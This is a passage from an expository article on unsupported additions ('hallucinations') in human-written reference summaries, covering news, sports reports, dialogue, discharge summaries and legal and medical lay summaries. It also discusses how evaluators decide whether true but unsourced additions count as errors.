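Counting names by software has a different weakness, which is that it can overcount additions. Dong and colleagues found an unmatched location in about a third of CNN/DM training references, more than the 18% to 25% in which human readers found an unsupported addition of any kind. A reader would therefore have to accept some of those locations as stated or implied.

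Even with these reservations, XSum is clearly an extreme case. Crowd workers in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* rated its references at only 0.37 for faithfulness, and Marfurt and Henderson chose CNN/DM for their own work because they consider XSum an outlier. Maynez and colleagues argue that if hallucination is a problem in XSum, it must also be one in datasets with longer summaries, because longer summaries are harder to produce. That may be true of models, but it doesn't hold for references, since CNN/DM's longer references go beyond their articles about a third as often as XSum's, though roughly one in five still does.

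### Are the additions true?

Maynez and colleagues ran a second round of annotation to find out whether hallucinated summaries were true. Three annotators judged the 1,869 system summaries using the articles, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary counted as false if it contradicted its article, and as true if the annotators found support for everything in it. The annotators agreed closely, with kappa between 0.88 and 0.91.

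Of each system's 500 summaries, between 2.6% (PTGEN) and 7.8% (BERTS2S) were unfaithful but unanimously judged true. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The published numbers give about 94% for the four systems combined, but just under 90% for BERTS2S alone.

"Erroneous" is a broad label here because the annotators judged whole summaries. One false detail made a summary erroneous, no matter how many true ones it contained. For example, a fifth system, which the researchers left out of the study because of its low scores, correctly added "2016" to its sentence about the London election but called the candidate Zac Goldwin. That sentence would count as erroneous. A summary that divided the annotators also counted as erroneous. When Cao and colleagues judged names, dates and numbers one by one in a later model's XSum summaries, slightly more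 of the unsupported ones were true than false.

Maynez and colleagues did not check whether the additions in the references were true, because "they were presumably factual". The study therefore shows that about three-quarters of XSum references contain something unsupported, but not how much of it is true. The data do not support the conclusion that the BBC's introductions are mostly false, though readers could get that impression from seeing the 73.1% for extrinsic hallucinations in references beside the "over 90%" for errors by systems.

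The presumption is sensible, because the journalists had covered the stories and the sentences were the most prominent lines of published articles. It would still have been worth testing. Local news can be hard to confirm years later, and Cao and colleagues labelled an unsupported name non-factual if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it. Checking the references in the same way would have shown how often annotators fail to confirm a statement that is probably true, and so how far to trust their verdicts on machine-written summaries.

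Other evidence on whether the additions are true is mostly indirect. Hasan and colleagues report that more than 75% of the XL-Sum references with extra information had additions such as first names, job titles or spelled-out acronyms. One reference has "President-elect Joe Biden" where the article never gives the name "Joe", and another writes out what "NHS" stands for. Professional journalists seldom get such things wrong. The near absence of contradictions, at most 1.2% in any of the datasets, also suggests that the additions are true, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a false addition need not contradict the article. If the reference about Katie Archibald had placed the race in Berlin, nothing in the remaining text would have contradicted it.

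Dong and colleagues go further and describe the datasets as full of entities that are factual yet unfaithful. Their main support is the Wikidata search, which linked about a third of the missing XSum locations to something in the article. Such a link makes an addition plausible but does not confirm the sentence it appears in. Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire, for example, but that does not show that a fire there severely damaged a factory. The check by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues against outside knowledge comes closer to testing truth, but the human summaries whose scores recovered under that check were of scientific papers, not news articles.

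Some additions would be hard to label as true or false even after a direct check. Guo and colleagues print an XL-Sum reference saying that 30 people could lose their jobs under plans by the dairy company First Milk. It places one of the two affected creameries in Pembrokeshire and the other in the Lake District. The remaining text says that 10 posts will go in Haverfordwest and 20 at a plant in Aspatria, Cumbria, but doesn't name the company. The total is easy to confirm, Haverfordwest is in Pembrokeshire, and a search would probably identify the company. However, Aspatria is a few miles outside the Lake District National Park, so an annotator could fairly mark the sentence as false, although few readers would consider it false.

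## Does the same thing happen outside news summaries?

People also add information that isn't in their sources when they report on basketball games, chat about a document, write hospital discharge summaries, or explain laws and medical research. In some of these settings they do so about as often as the BBC's journalists, but for different reasons.

### Basketball reports and Wikipedia tables

RotoWire is a dataset of about 4,900 reports on professional basketball games. Sports journalists wrote the reports for a website, and researchers later paired each one with the game's box score, which consists of tables of team and player statistics. Developers use the pairs to train programs that turn data into text.

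In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) could match only about 60% of the reports' content to the tables. One report describes Houston's 108–96 win over Denver. The tables contain the score and Dwight Howard's 26 points for Houston. They don't show that Howard had missed the previous 11 games with a knee injury, that Houston had won six of its last seven games, or that the teams would meet again in Denver on Wednesday.

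Wang sorted the unmatched sentences in 30 reports into five types:

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| History | A player's career high | 43.9% |
| Schedule | The next game | 21.0% |
| Events during the game | A winning shot with one second left | 14.7% |
| Inference | A player carried the team | 14.7% |
| Totals across players | Two stars' combined points | 5.7% |

Some of these are not hallucinations under the definition of Maynez and colleagues, which allows inference. The tables list 26 points for Howard and 24 for James Harden, so they entail that the two scored 50 together. Whether they entail that Howard carried the team is a matter of opinion. But almost two-thirds of the unmatched sentences are about history or schedule, which nobody could infer from one game's statistics. *Map&Make* (2025), which studies the reverse task of building tables from the reports, also notes that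 the reports often cover recent form, winning streaks and upcoming fixtures.

To make a cleaner dataset, Wang cut the passages with no matching numbers, which shortened the average report from 14 sentences to fewer than nine. The cut is fairly coarse, because one matching number is enough to keep a sentence. The report on Houston mentions in a single sentence that Howard was supposed to play only 24 minutes and that he scored 26 points, so the unsupported limit could remain in the dataset. Basketball fans would presumably want to read about the injury and the next game, but the box score includes neither, so a program that receives only the box score would have to make those details up.

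Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) removed unsupported content phrase by phrase in *ToTTo*. Their software searched Wikipedia for sentences that seemed to describe a table, for example because a sentence shared at least three values with one row. Annotators then marked the table cells that supported each sentence and deleted every phrase that the cells did not support. They found no support for about 30% of the sentences. Among the rest, the deletions changed 85.3% and reduced the average length from 26.6 to 15.9 words and punctuation marks.

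One sentence said that the sprinter Gabriele Becker was selected for the 1995 World Championships after winning a German under-23 title. The table lists only international competitions, so the edited sentence omits the title and the selection and mentions only that Becker competed at the championships, individually and in the relay. Sometimes the deletions remove the main point. A sentence about a runner named Webb failing to qualify for the Beijing Olympics became one about Webb finishing fifth at the Olympic trials.

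The 85.3% mostly reflects how loosely the software matched sentences to tables. The Wikipedia editors were not trying to describe a table, so the figure is little evidence of how often people add facts when they do. The sentences that still went beyond the table after editing are better evidence. Raters judged 93.6% of the edited sentences faithful, and 12% of a random sample of 100 required background information.

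### Conversations about a document

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, two people chat about a topic while reading a short text about it. Developers use the replies to train chatbots that are supposed to pass on what the text contains. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three datasets of such conversations, all written by paid crowd workers. Two linguists judged 200 replies from each dataset and counted a reply as hallucinated if the text did not fully support it.

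| Dataset | Average length of the text | Entirely hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 27 words | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% |
| CMU-DoG | 215 words | 61.4% | 5.1% | 66.5% | 16.2% |
| TopicalChat | 300 words | 46.8% | 17.1% | 63.9% | 22.9% |

The remaining replies either were too vague to contain a fact, or were supported but unhelpful in the conversation. When four crowd workers judged a larger sample of 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, the total rose to 74.4%.

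These rates resemble XSum's, but the hallucinated content is different. In each dataset, more than half of the hallucinations were statements about the speaker, such as an opinion, a feeling or a personal experience. For example, if the text describes a film, a speaker might reply that they loved it as a child. A journalist would seldom include this in a news summary. Other replies added claims about the topic, which could be true or false.

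Dziri and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers had little incentive to stick to the text, so they drew on their own knowledge or even played a fictional character. Speakers in TopicalChat had about 11 times as much text as those in Wizard of Wikipedia but strayed from it about as often. This suggests that a shortage of material wasn't the reason, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

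Dziri and colleagues accept that sharing opinions and feelings is natural in conversation, but object that speakers often did so instead of using the text. Using these replies as model answers is also a problem because a statement that can be true when a person writes it, such as that they loved a film as a child, would be false coming from a chatbot.

### Hospital discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever treats the patient next. Researchers usually treat the notes from the hospital stay as the source. But the doctor has also talked with the patient and colleagues, and may have read older records and letters.

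Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, tried to trace where the content of discharge summaries comes from. They divided 24 summaries from five Japanese hospitals into 772 segments, each with one piece of medical information. They found no basis in the notes from the stay for 38.7% of the segments, not counting information that a medical professional could easily infer. 87% of the summaries had at least one such segment.

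Annotators, including two medical professionals, then judged where the missing information probably came from. They attributed 43.3% of it to the patient's past records and 18.4% to referral letters. Most of the rest came from other documents, such as outpatient notes and test results. Only 10.9% came from no document. This included the doctor's reasoning, plans for after discharge, and shorthand such as "no significant change". In the parts of the summaries about the stay itself, the share from no document was 29.9%.

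The sample is small, and the rate of unsupported segments ranged from 23% at one hospital to 60% at another. Ando and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in the hospitals' record software. If they are right, whether a doctor's statement counts as a hallucination can depend on where the system stores a document.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, studied a larger sample from a Boston hospital. For each of 100 patients, they took the doctor's account of the hospital stay and had a language model write another from the available notes. They split these accounts into 13,290 statements, counting whole sentences and smaller claims separately. Three clinicians checked each statement against the notes without knowing who or what had written it, and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "Not Addressed" (absent from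 the notes).

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database that contains intensive-care notes and reports on scans and heart tests, but no notes from other wards or outpatient visits. The doctors also had access to the missing notes and to conversations at the bedside, while the model had only the database. Chung and colleagues attribute the high number of unsupported statements in the doctors' accounts to this difference.

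The clinicians also found the doctors' accounts harder to judge. On the smaller claims, two clinicians gave the same label 73.3% of the time for the doctors' text and 88.5% for the model's. Most disagreements involved statements that at least one clinician marked as unsupported or absent. On those statements, agreement was about as low for the model's text as for the doctors', or lower. The overall gap therefore seems to arise because the doctors' accounts contained many more such statements.

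Doctors mostly do better in studies that measure errors instead of missing support. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had senior physicians compare doctor-written and model-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. Junior doctors had first spent up to three minutes editing each summary. In 26% of 200 ratings, the physicians judged that the doctor's version had less made-up or mistaken content. They preferred the model's version on this point in 9.5% and saw no difference in the rest. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that, at a Dutch hospital, both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of 292 cases, compared with 85.3% for the model's.

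A third comparison, also of 100 hospital stays, found that doctors' accounts were just as likely as a model's to contain hallucination-type errors. The researchers, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*, suggested that the doctors may have had new information that was not yet in the notes, or may have misremembered what happened. It would be hard to tell which from the notes alone.

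People seem to add less when the record is complete. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* compared human and AI summaries with transcripts of the conversations they summarised, and the AI summaries more often contained information missing from the transcript. A transcript records nearly everything said, so a careful human writer has fewer other sources of facts.

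The next doctor will usually want the additions in a discharge summary, since they include diagnoses and plans. But a program can't supply a plan that the doctor never wrote down. Ando and colleagues conclude that software should draft the summary and a person should finish it.

### Laws and medical research

Legal experts add information because a law is hard to understand without its history. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025), in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, studied expert summaries of European Union legal acts and of French legal documents. They used software to extract the names of laws, organisations, places and people. About two-thirds of the names in the summaries did not appear in the document: 66% for the EU acts and 68% for the French documents. (Their counts by type of name imply about 62% for the EU acts.)

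One of the EU acts is a March 2019 regulation on the prospectuses that companies publish when they offer securities to the public. The expert summary also lists Regulation 2020/1273, a later amendment that the original regulation could not have mentioned. But a lawyer who relied on a summary without the amendment might apply outdated rules.

Bendahman and colleagues want programs to make such additions too. They call the experts' additions "abstractions" rather than "hallucinations", and assume that they are factual because experts wrote them, much as Maynez and colleagues presumed that the BBC's journalists were right. This assumption would be easy to test, since anyone can look up whether one regulation amends another. By their counts, about 40% of the added names in the EU summaries and 66% of those in the French ones appear in another document in the same dataset.

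Medical researchers add explanations when they write for the public. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) examined 200 plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many medical studies. Each summary was compared with the review's scientific abstract, which the same researchers had written. Annotators with biomedical training classified 44% of the 2,740 summary sentences as explanations that introduced new content. They could not verify 66% of these explanations against the abstract, or 29% of all the sentences.

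Only 7% of the explanations were definitions, while 44% gave background and 42% concerned the review's methods or results. Writers can't learn what a particular review found from general medical knowledge, so they presumably took these details from the full review, which the dataset leaves out. The abstract supported some of them, but the annotators must have been unable to verify at least 95 of the 512 explanations about methods or results.

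These proportions are rough. The annotators agreed only moderately on whether a sentence was an explanation (kappa = 0.43). You and Guo also chose the 200 most readable summaries from a larger collection, and these may contain more explanation than is usual.

Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, found a similar pattern in 121 human-written lay summaries of cancer research. Five language models compared each statement with the title and abstract of the summarized paper. A majority rejected 40.6% of the statements, compared with 9.6% for scientific summaries written by language models.

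This is a poor comparison of human and machine accuracy. The humans wrote for the public and the models for specialists, and they summarized different papers. The models also worked from the same titles and abstracts that the judges used, while the humans could draw on the whole paper. Stenzl and colleagues suggest that the human writers added context for lay readers, the same explanation that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues gave for SciNews.

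Whether readers benefit from the extra explanation depends on what they already know. August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, gave people summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. The simplest versions generally worked best for people who knew little about the topic. People who knew more did not benefit and were more likely to skip parts, often the part about the study's limitations. In one experiment, the simple summaries were longer because they explained details instead of leaving them out, and again only readers who knew little about the topic benefited.

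### Where an addition comes from and how to check it

The additions in all these settings, and in the news summaries, have three main origins, and each calls for a different check.

| Origin | Examples | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| General or specialist knowledge | Cambridgeshire; the definition of a medical term; an amendment to a law | Look it up in a reference work or database |
| Private knowledge of the case | What a patient said at the bedside; a doctor's plan; a speaker's opinion of a film | Ask the writer or someone else who was there, or find a recording |
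| Facts lost when researchers built the dataset | Paris as the venue of Archibald's race; Howard's injury; the contents of a referral letter | Recover the missing document, or find another account of the same events |

You and Guo tested the first kind of check. They had a language model falsify the summaries' sentences, then measured how well an automatic score separated the true versions from the false ones. For explanations, the score ranked a true text above a false one about 73% of the time when it used only the abstract. Adding medical textbooks and a clinical reference work raised this to 81%. The improvement is modest, perhaps partly because textbooks don't contain the results of a particular review. As with Wikidata, the reference work must also fit the date of the text.

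A search that finds nothing is not evidence against a statement based on private knowledge, because no textbook or database will confirm what a patient told a doctor that morning. Such information made up only about 4% of all segments in the summaries that Ando and colleagues studied, but it included some of the doctors' reasoning and plans.

Recovering lost documents would settle more cases. Past records and referral letters would cover about 62% of the information that Ando and colleagues could not find in the notes, and the results of earlier games and the league's schedule would support many of the unmatched sentences in RotoWire. This doesn't work for XSum, because the missing text is the reference itself. If the sentence about Archibald were put back into the article, the reference would be faithful only because it supported itself. An independent check would need another report of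 the race.

Readers often can't tell from the source and the summary alone which check is appropriate. Suppose a discharge summary says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the notes in MIMIC-III don't mention it. The doctor may have read about the allergy in an outpatient note that the database lacks, heard about it from the patient, or confused the patient with someone else. The clinicians who worked with Chung and colleagues would have had to label the statement "Not Addressed" in all three cases.

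## Is a true statement that the source does not support an error?

The Wimblington fire was in Cambridgeshire, but researchers disagree about whether a summary may say so when the article doesn't. On the strict view, the county is an error because a summary should contain only what its source supports. On the tolerant view, it is a welcome addition because it is true and tells readers where the fire was. Others think that neither answer holds in general, and that whoever sets the task has to say which additions they will accept. Maynez and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers had no consensus on this, and researchers still disagree in papers published since then.

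### Why count a true addition as an error?

The main argument for the strict view is that readers can check a strict summary using only the source. If any claim lacks a supporting passage, the summary is wrong. This test stops working once writers may add facts of their own. A reader of the article about the fire would need a map to tell whether "Cambridgeshire" or "Oxfordshire" is correct.

Readers also tend to assume that what is in a summary was in the document. Suppose a lawyer summarises a witness statement and adds, correctly, that the road was icy that night. The summary gives the impression that the witness mentioned the ice, which could matter a great deal in court. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Harmful Factuality* that a summary in law, medicine or scientific research must preserve even the source's mistakes.

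A more practical argument applies mainly to machines. A journalist who adds a county is usually right, but a summarisation model adds true and false details in the same confident tone. If nobody can reliably tell them apart, forbidding all additions is the safest rule, even for someone who sees nothing wrong with a true one. The argument would no longer hold if checking became reliable enough.

### Strict readers also use background knowledge

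The strict view is less simple than it sounds. A source supports not only what it states but also what a reader can infer from it, and most inferences draw on some outside knowledge. Researchers on textual entailment have argued about how much to allow since 2005, when the competitions called the Recognising Textual Entailment challenges were getting started. (The NIST competition was the seventh.)

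The most widely cited definition from these challenges, like the one in the NIST guidelines, relies on what a typical reader would infer. Korman, Mack and colleagues explain in *Defining Textual Entailment* why a purely logical definition would be inadequate. "There are Algerians in Paris" clearly seems to entail "There are Algerians in France". But the reader has to know that Paris is in France, and logic alone doesn't guarantee that, because Paris could become part of another country.

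The linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch wanted clearer boundaries, and in 2005 they distinguished what necessarily follows from a text's words, what a choice of words conventionally implies, and what readers conclude by assuming that the writer is cooperative. In an example of the last, from Korman and colleagues, a reader concludes from "Most of the passengers survived" that some died. The three linguists also recognised general world knowledge as a basis for inference, though a less clearly defined one, and argued that some of the challenge's examples fitted none of these categories.

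The computer scientist Christopher Manning defended the looser approach. His paper *Robust Textual Inference* (2006) described the task as drawing the conclusions a human would draw from a text, using whatever common-sense knowledge that takes. In one example from the debate, a text reports that Jorma Ollila joined Nokia in 1985 and took the helm in 1992. Most people would conclude that he has been Nokia's chief executive, although the text doesn't give the title. A program that couldn't draw this conclusion would be of little use for finding out who has run which company.

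Korman and colleagues propose changing the definition to ask whether a typical reader would be justified in drawing the inference, not just whether the reader would draw it. Under either definition, the answer depends on what typical readers know. Nearly everyone knows that Paris is in France, so an annotator should accept "France". Most people have never heard of Wimblington, so the same annotator should probably reject "Cambridgeshire", although both replace a place with the larger area that contains it. If the typical reader is a reader of the Wisbech Standard, the annotator should accept "Cambridgeshire" too, because most of those readers know where Wimblington is.

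The strict view permits only additions that readers could have supplied themselves, which are the least useful, and forbids those that would tell readers something new. A defender of the strict view can reply that a reader who needs to be told a fact such as the county is also unable to notice when it is wrong. Both points are correct, and much of the disagreement is about which matters more.

### Why accept true additions?

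Maynez and colleagues consider hallucinations acceptable if they improve a summary and it remains factual with respect to the document and the relevant background knowledge. Cao and colleagues give an example from a news article about asylum seekers that refers to "Mr Juncker". A summary by the language model BART calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", though neither the title nor the first name is in the article. Readers who don't follow European politics need the title to understand why his speech was news.

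The Wikidata links that Dong and colleagues traced also support the tolerant case, because a reader could use them to check an addition such as "Cambridgeshire" in a few seconds. A summary could include a link for each addition, which partly answers the argument from checking. A link confirming that the road was icy wouldn't help the lawyer, who needs to know whether the source said so.

Dong and colleagues also built a system that makes such additions. One program writes a summary, the system blanks out the names, and a second program with access to a database of facts fills in the blanks. In the summary of the Wimblington fire, the system changed "a recycling centre in Oxfordshire" to "a plastic recycling centre in Cambridgeshire". A strict annotator would object to the county in both versions, but a tolerant one could prefer the second because Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire.

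The overall results were more mixed. Among places that the article didn't mention, the share that matched the reference rose from 68.7% to 73.4%, but for organisations it fell from 66.8% to 50.1%. Dong and colleagues suggest that the database covers some kinds of entity better than others, or that the relevant facts are harder to pick out. A name that differs from the reference may still be factually correct. Still, a database of true facts is not enough, because the program must also choose the fact that fits the sentence.

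### How many of a model's additions are true?

The practical value of tolerating additions depends on how often they are true. Cao and colleagues had BART summarise 800 articles from XSum's test set and extracted 2,838 entities from the summaries, including dates and numbers as well as names. Two of the researchers and three graduate students then labelled each entity, using Wikipedia and Google when the article didn't give enough information. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81.

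| Label | Example | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | Edinburgh Zoo, which the article mentions | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| True addition | Cardiff, as a location that the article leaves out | 441 | 15.5% |
| False or unconfirmed addition | Waverley, as the name of a café | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misused detail from the article | Swansea, as the site of a power station, when it is where a man comes from | 55 | 1.9% |

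Cao and colleagues conclude that more than half of the hallucinated entities are factual. This is true of additions (441 of 862, or 51%), but the share falls to 48% if the misused details also count as hallucinations. Both shares are much higher than in the study by Maynez and colleagues, who found that over 90% of hallucinations were erroneous.

Part of the difference arises because Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries instead of single entities, but this can't explain all of it. The BART summaries contained 917 unsupported entities, little more than one per summary. If a summary has two, and each is as likely to be true as false, both will be true about a quarter of the time. Counting by summary might therefore reduce the share of true cases from a half to about a third, but hardly to less than a tenth.

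The rest probably has several causes, including the requirement by Maynez and colleagues that all three annotators agree. Their annotators also judged everything in the sentence, including who did what to whom, so they could reject a summary that got every name right but described an event that never happened. The models also differed. BART was pretrained on a large amount of general text before it was trained on XSum, and Maynez and colleagues had already found that the only pretrained model in their annotation study produced the most true additions. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require labeling the same summaries in both ways.

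According to the more recent figures, a name that appears in a BART summary but not in the article is right about half the time. That is a good reason to check the additions rather than accept or reject them all.

### Separating true additions from false ones

Cao and colleagues built a detector for this purpose. It compares how probable an entity is with and without the source. Let e be the entity, c the rest of the summary and S the source:

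prior probability = P(e | c)

posterior probability = P(e | c, S)

If an entity has several words or word pieces, the detector multiplies their probabilities in order. It gets the prior from BART, which can fill in blanks in ordinary text. The posterior comes from a second version of BART, which the researchers trained to restore one blanked-out entity in each XSum reference, using the article and the remaining words of the reference.

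If the source gives no evidence for an entity, adding the source should change the entity's probability very little. For example, without the article, dozens of counties could fill the blank in "a fire at a plastics factory in ___", so each has a low probability. The article mentions Wimblington, which should make "Cambridgeshire" much more probable, but not "Oxfordshire". The detector uses the entity's probability with and without the source, and whether the entity appears in the source. It then finds the 20 entities most similar on these measures among those that people have already labelled, and uses their labels to classify the new one.

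The model was trained on XSum references, so the posterior depends partly on what a BBC journalist would probably write about such an article, including the usual additions, and not only on what the article supports. Cao and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained another version on CNN/DM. Many of the true additions had a very low posterior in that version and a high one in the XSum version, so much of the necessary knowledge seems to have come from XSum. This knowledge allows the detector to recognise true additions, but it also ties the detector to what was true when those references were written.

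On the question of whether an entity is factual, the detector was right 90.95% of the time. A method that accepted only entities found in the article managed 81.25%. However, about 85% of the labelled entities (leaving out the misused details, which the researchers discarded) were factual, so a program that accepted everything would have been right about 85% of the time. The detector did less well when it had to separate true additions both from false ones and from supported entities:

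| Label | Share of the detector's labels that were correct | Share of such entities that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| True addition | 60.8% | 84.9% |
| False addition | 71.4% | 56.2% |

The detector missed almost half of the false additions. Some of the entities it wrongly called true additions were in the source, and those mistakes are harmless. But the published rates imply that at least a fifth of the entities it called true additions were false. The detector also correlated only weakly with people's judgements of whole summaries (0.18 on one set of XSum summaries and 0.27 on another), although it did better than the other measures compared. An editor could use it to decide which names to check first, but it is not accurate enough to justify printing every addition it approves.

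### Additions that used to be true

The title in the Juncker example was correct when the article appeared, but Juncker left the post in 2019. A program that gave him the same title in a summary of a 2022 article would be wrong. Job titles are among the additions that readers find most useful, but they go out of date sooner than most others.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, measured how often this happens. They used Wikidata to find politicians whose positions had changed after 2019, and collected BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned these people and positions. They then summarised the articles with PEGASUS, a model whose training data were older than the articles. A 2021 CNN article describes President Joe Biden signing executive orders on vaccines, but the summary calls him "Vice President Joe Biden". The summary of a 2020 BBC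 article has Prime Minister David Cameron defending the government's response to the coronavirus, where the article names Boris Johnson.

Two of the researchers labelled each summary in a sample of 150 articles per broadcaster. They called a hallucination factual if it was true when the article appeared, and outdated if it had been true only before then.

| PEGASUS summaries of articles from 2020 to 2022 | Any hallucination | Outdated hallucination |
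|---|---|---|
| BBC articles, after training on XSum | 61.1% | 39.8% |
| CNN articles, after training on CNN/DM | 10.2% | 3.9% |

The percentages fit totals of 108 and 127 summaries, so they seem to exclude those on which the two researchers disagreed. They are also not typical of news in general, because every article was chosen for a fact that had changed. The contrast between the two rows is more informative, and Cheang and colleagues attribute it to the references. XSum references often contain names that the article lacks, so the model learns to rely on its memory and to associate pairs such as "Prime Minister" and "David Cameron". A model without general pretraining, which could have learned such pairs only from XSum, still produced outdated hallucinations in 33.3% of the BBC summaries.

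PEGASUS is an old model, and current ones are trained on plenty of text about Boris Johnson as prime minister. But every model's training data end at some date, and articles keep appearing after it. The tolerant view therefore needs a rule for the time at which an addition must be true, and it isn't obvious which time to choose. Cheang and colleagues use the date of the article, which makes sense for news. That date would not suit the expert summary of the EU's 2019 prospectus regulation, which lists an amendment from 2020. The addition is useful because it is more recent than the source.

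### Sources that are wrong

When a source is mistaken, a summary can't be both faithful and factual on that point. In an example from Li and colleagues, a student's essay describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher asks a language model for a summary, and the summary describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is true, but it hides the student's mistake, which the teacher needs to know about.

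Li and colleagues tested how often models do this by taking 1,000 Wikipedia passages and replacing names in them with plausible wrong ones. In one version, a program picked a word that was close to the original in a language model's internal representation. In another, GPT-4o suggested a substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. They then asked several models to summarize the passages and counted how often the models replaced the wrong name with the right one.

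With the first kind of replacement, GPT-4o restored the original name in just over 5% of cases, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often. Among the open Llama models, an eight-billion-parameter version restored names about twice as often as a one-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues think larger models do this more because they have more knowledge with which to overrule the source. If so, greater knowledge makes a model's additions more reliable but also makes unrequested corrections more common. The position of the name mattered even more than the size of the model. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the altered names in the first quarter of a passage, but only 1% in the last quarter.

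These rates probably understate the problem for names that appear in a summary, because a short summary omits many names and those cases count in the total. But some of the corrections may not come from the model's memory. If someone changes one name in a passage about Confucius, the rest of the passage may still suggest that he was Chinese, and a careful human summariser might draw the same conclusion. Instructing the model to use only the knowledge in the given text roughly halved the rate, which suggests that memory caused a good part of it.

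The tolerant researchers don't defend silent corrections. Maynez and colleagues, for example, counted a summary as false if it contradicted its article. So the strict and tolerant views agree about Confucius, and differ only on statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A human summariser can instead report the claim and point out the mistake, for example by writing that the essay wrongly calls Confucius an American. The teacher then learns both what the student wrote and that it needs correcting.

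Another reason to follow the source when it conflicts with outside knowledge is that a model may be unable to tell which is correct. Changing "American" to "Chinese" in the summary of the essay corrects an error, and changing "President" to "Vice President" in the summary about Biden introduces one, but in both cases the model replaces what the source states with what it learned in training. News is largely about things that have changed, so a news summariser that overrides its sources will often get the new information wrong.

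### Letting the task decide

Liu and colleagues offer a way to write such rules down. They ask every evaluator to state a standard of truth, which includes a reference world model that defines what counts as true for the task. For a summary, this might be the article alone, or the article together with an encyclopedia. The evaluator also specifies which parts of this reference the model being evaluated can see, and sets a conflict policy for what takes priority when sources disagree. Together, these choices determine whether a claim is true, false or unknown.

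The strict and tolerant views are then different settings. The table shows the results of applying four such settings to the county in the fire summary and to the correction of the student's essay.

| What counts as true | "The fire was in Cambridgeshire" (the article doesn't give the county) | "Confucius was Chinese" (the essay calls him American) |
|---|---|---|
| The source, and nothing that it omits | False | False |
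| The source, with no verdict on what it omits | Unknown | False |
| The source and general facts; the source wins conflicts | True | False |
| The source and general facts; general facts win conflicts | True | True |

The first row suits the witness statement. The third is close to the position of Maynez and colleagues and seems the most sensible for news, where readers want to know the county but also need to know what the article reported. The last would be a strange way to summarise an essay for a teacher, but it could suit a student who wants a reliable introduction to Confucius and doesn't care what any particular text says.

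The definition in the second row has a weakness, because it counts only false claims as hallucinations. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the system retrieves a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. The capital is false, but the population is only unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination by itself, although the model evidently made it up. A summary claiming that an arsonist started the Wimblington fire would also pass under this definition. An evaluator who wants to catch inventions needs another rule for unknown claims. The evaluator must then either treat "Cambridgeshire" and the arsonist differently or accept the strict view.

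Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of policy can be subjective. Their scheme sets out the decision, but evaluators still need the arguments about checking, usefulness and misattribution to make it. The scheme works best when the writer and the evaluator have the same instructions. The BBC's journalists were writing introductions to their own articles, and nobody had told them to treat the remaining text as the only source. An evaluator who applies the first row to the journalists' sentences can judge whether those sentences are suitable references under that rule, but not whether the journalists made a mistake.

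## Can annotators agree on where background knowledge begins?

An annotator deciding whether an article supports "Cambridgeshire" needs a rule about background knowledge, and researchers' rules differ widely. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) let annotators accept a name missing from the article if they could infer it. Their example is "USA" when the article mentions New York. A name that required "world knowledge beyond general understanding" counted as a hallucination, even if an outside source would have confirmed it.

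*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) sets a much stricter rule for a language model that checks summaries of clinical notes. The model must reject any statement that requires an inference, and must not use "clinical knowledge, reasoning, or common sense". Under this rule even "USA" fails. But the rule still leaves some borderline cases. In one of the paper's examples, the model flags a patient's gender as unspecified, although the note calls the patient "he". Going from "he" to "male" is also an inference, though few readers would notice making it.

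### Agreement about names

Akani and colleagues tried their rule on summaries of CNN/DM articles by the language model BART. From 50 summaries they took 145 names and quantities that appear in the article word for word, and 145 that do not. Three annotators judged all 290. Of the 145 without an exact match, 86 were variants of something in the article, such as a date in another format, and 59 were absent from it. By majority vote, the annotators judged that 17 of these 59 could be inferred and that the other 42 (71%) were hallucinations.

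Some of the 42 may have been true but too obscure for the annotators to accept, so the 71% is not an error rate. The annotators judged that the summaries used 88% of the inferable names correctly, close to the 90% for names that were in the article.

Each pair of annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.63. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

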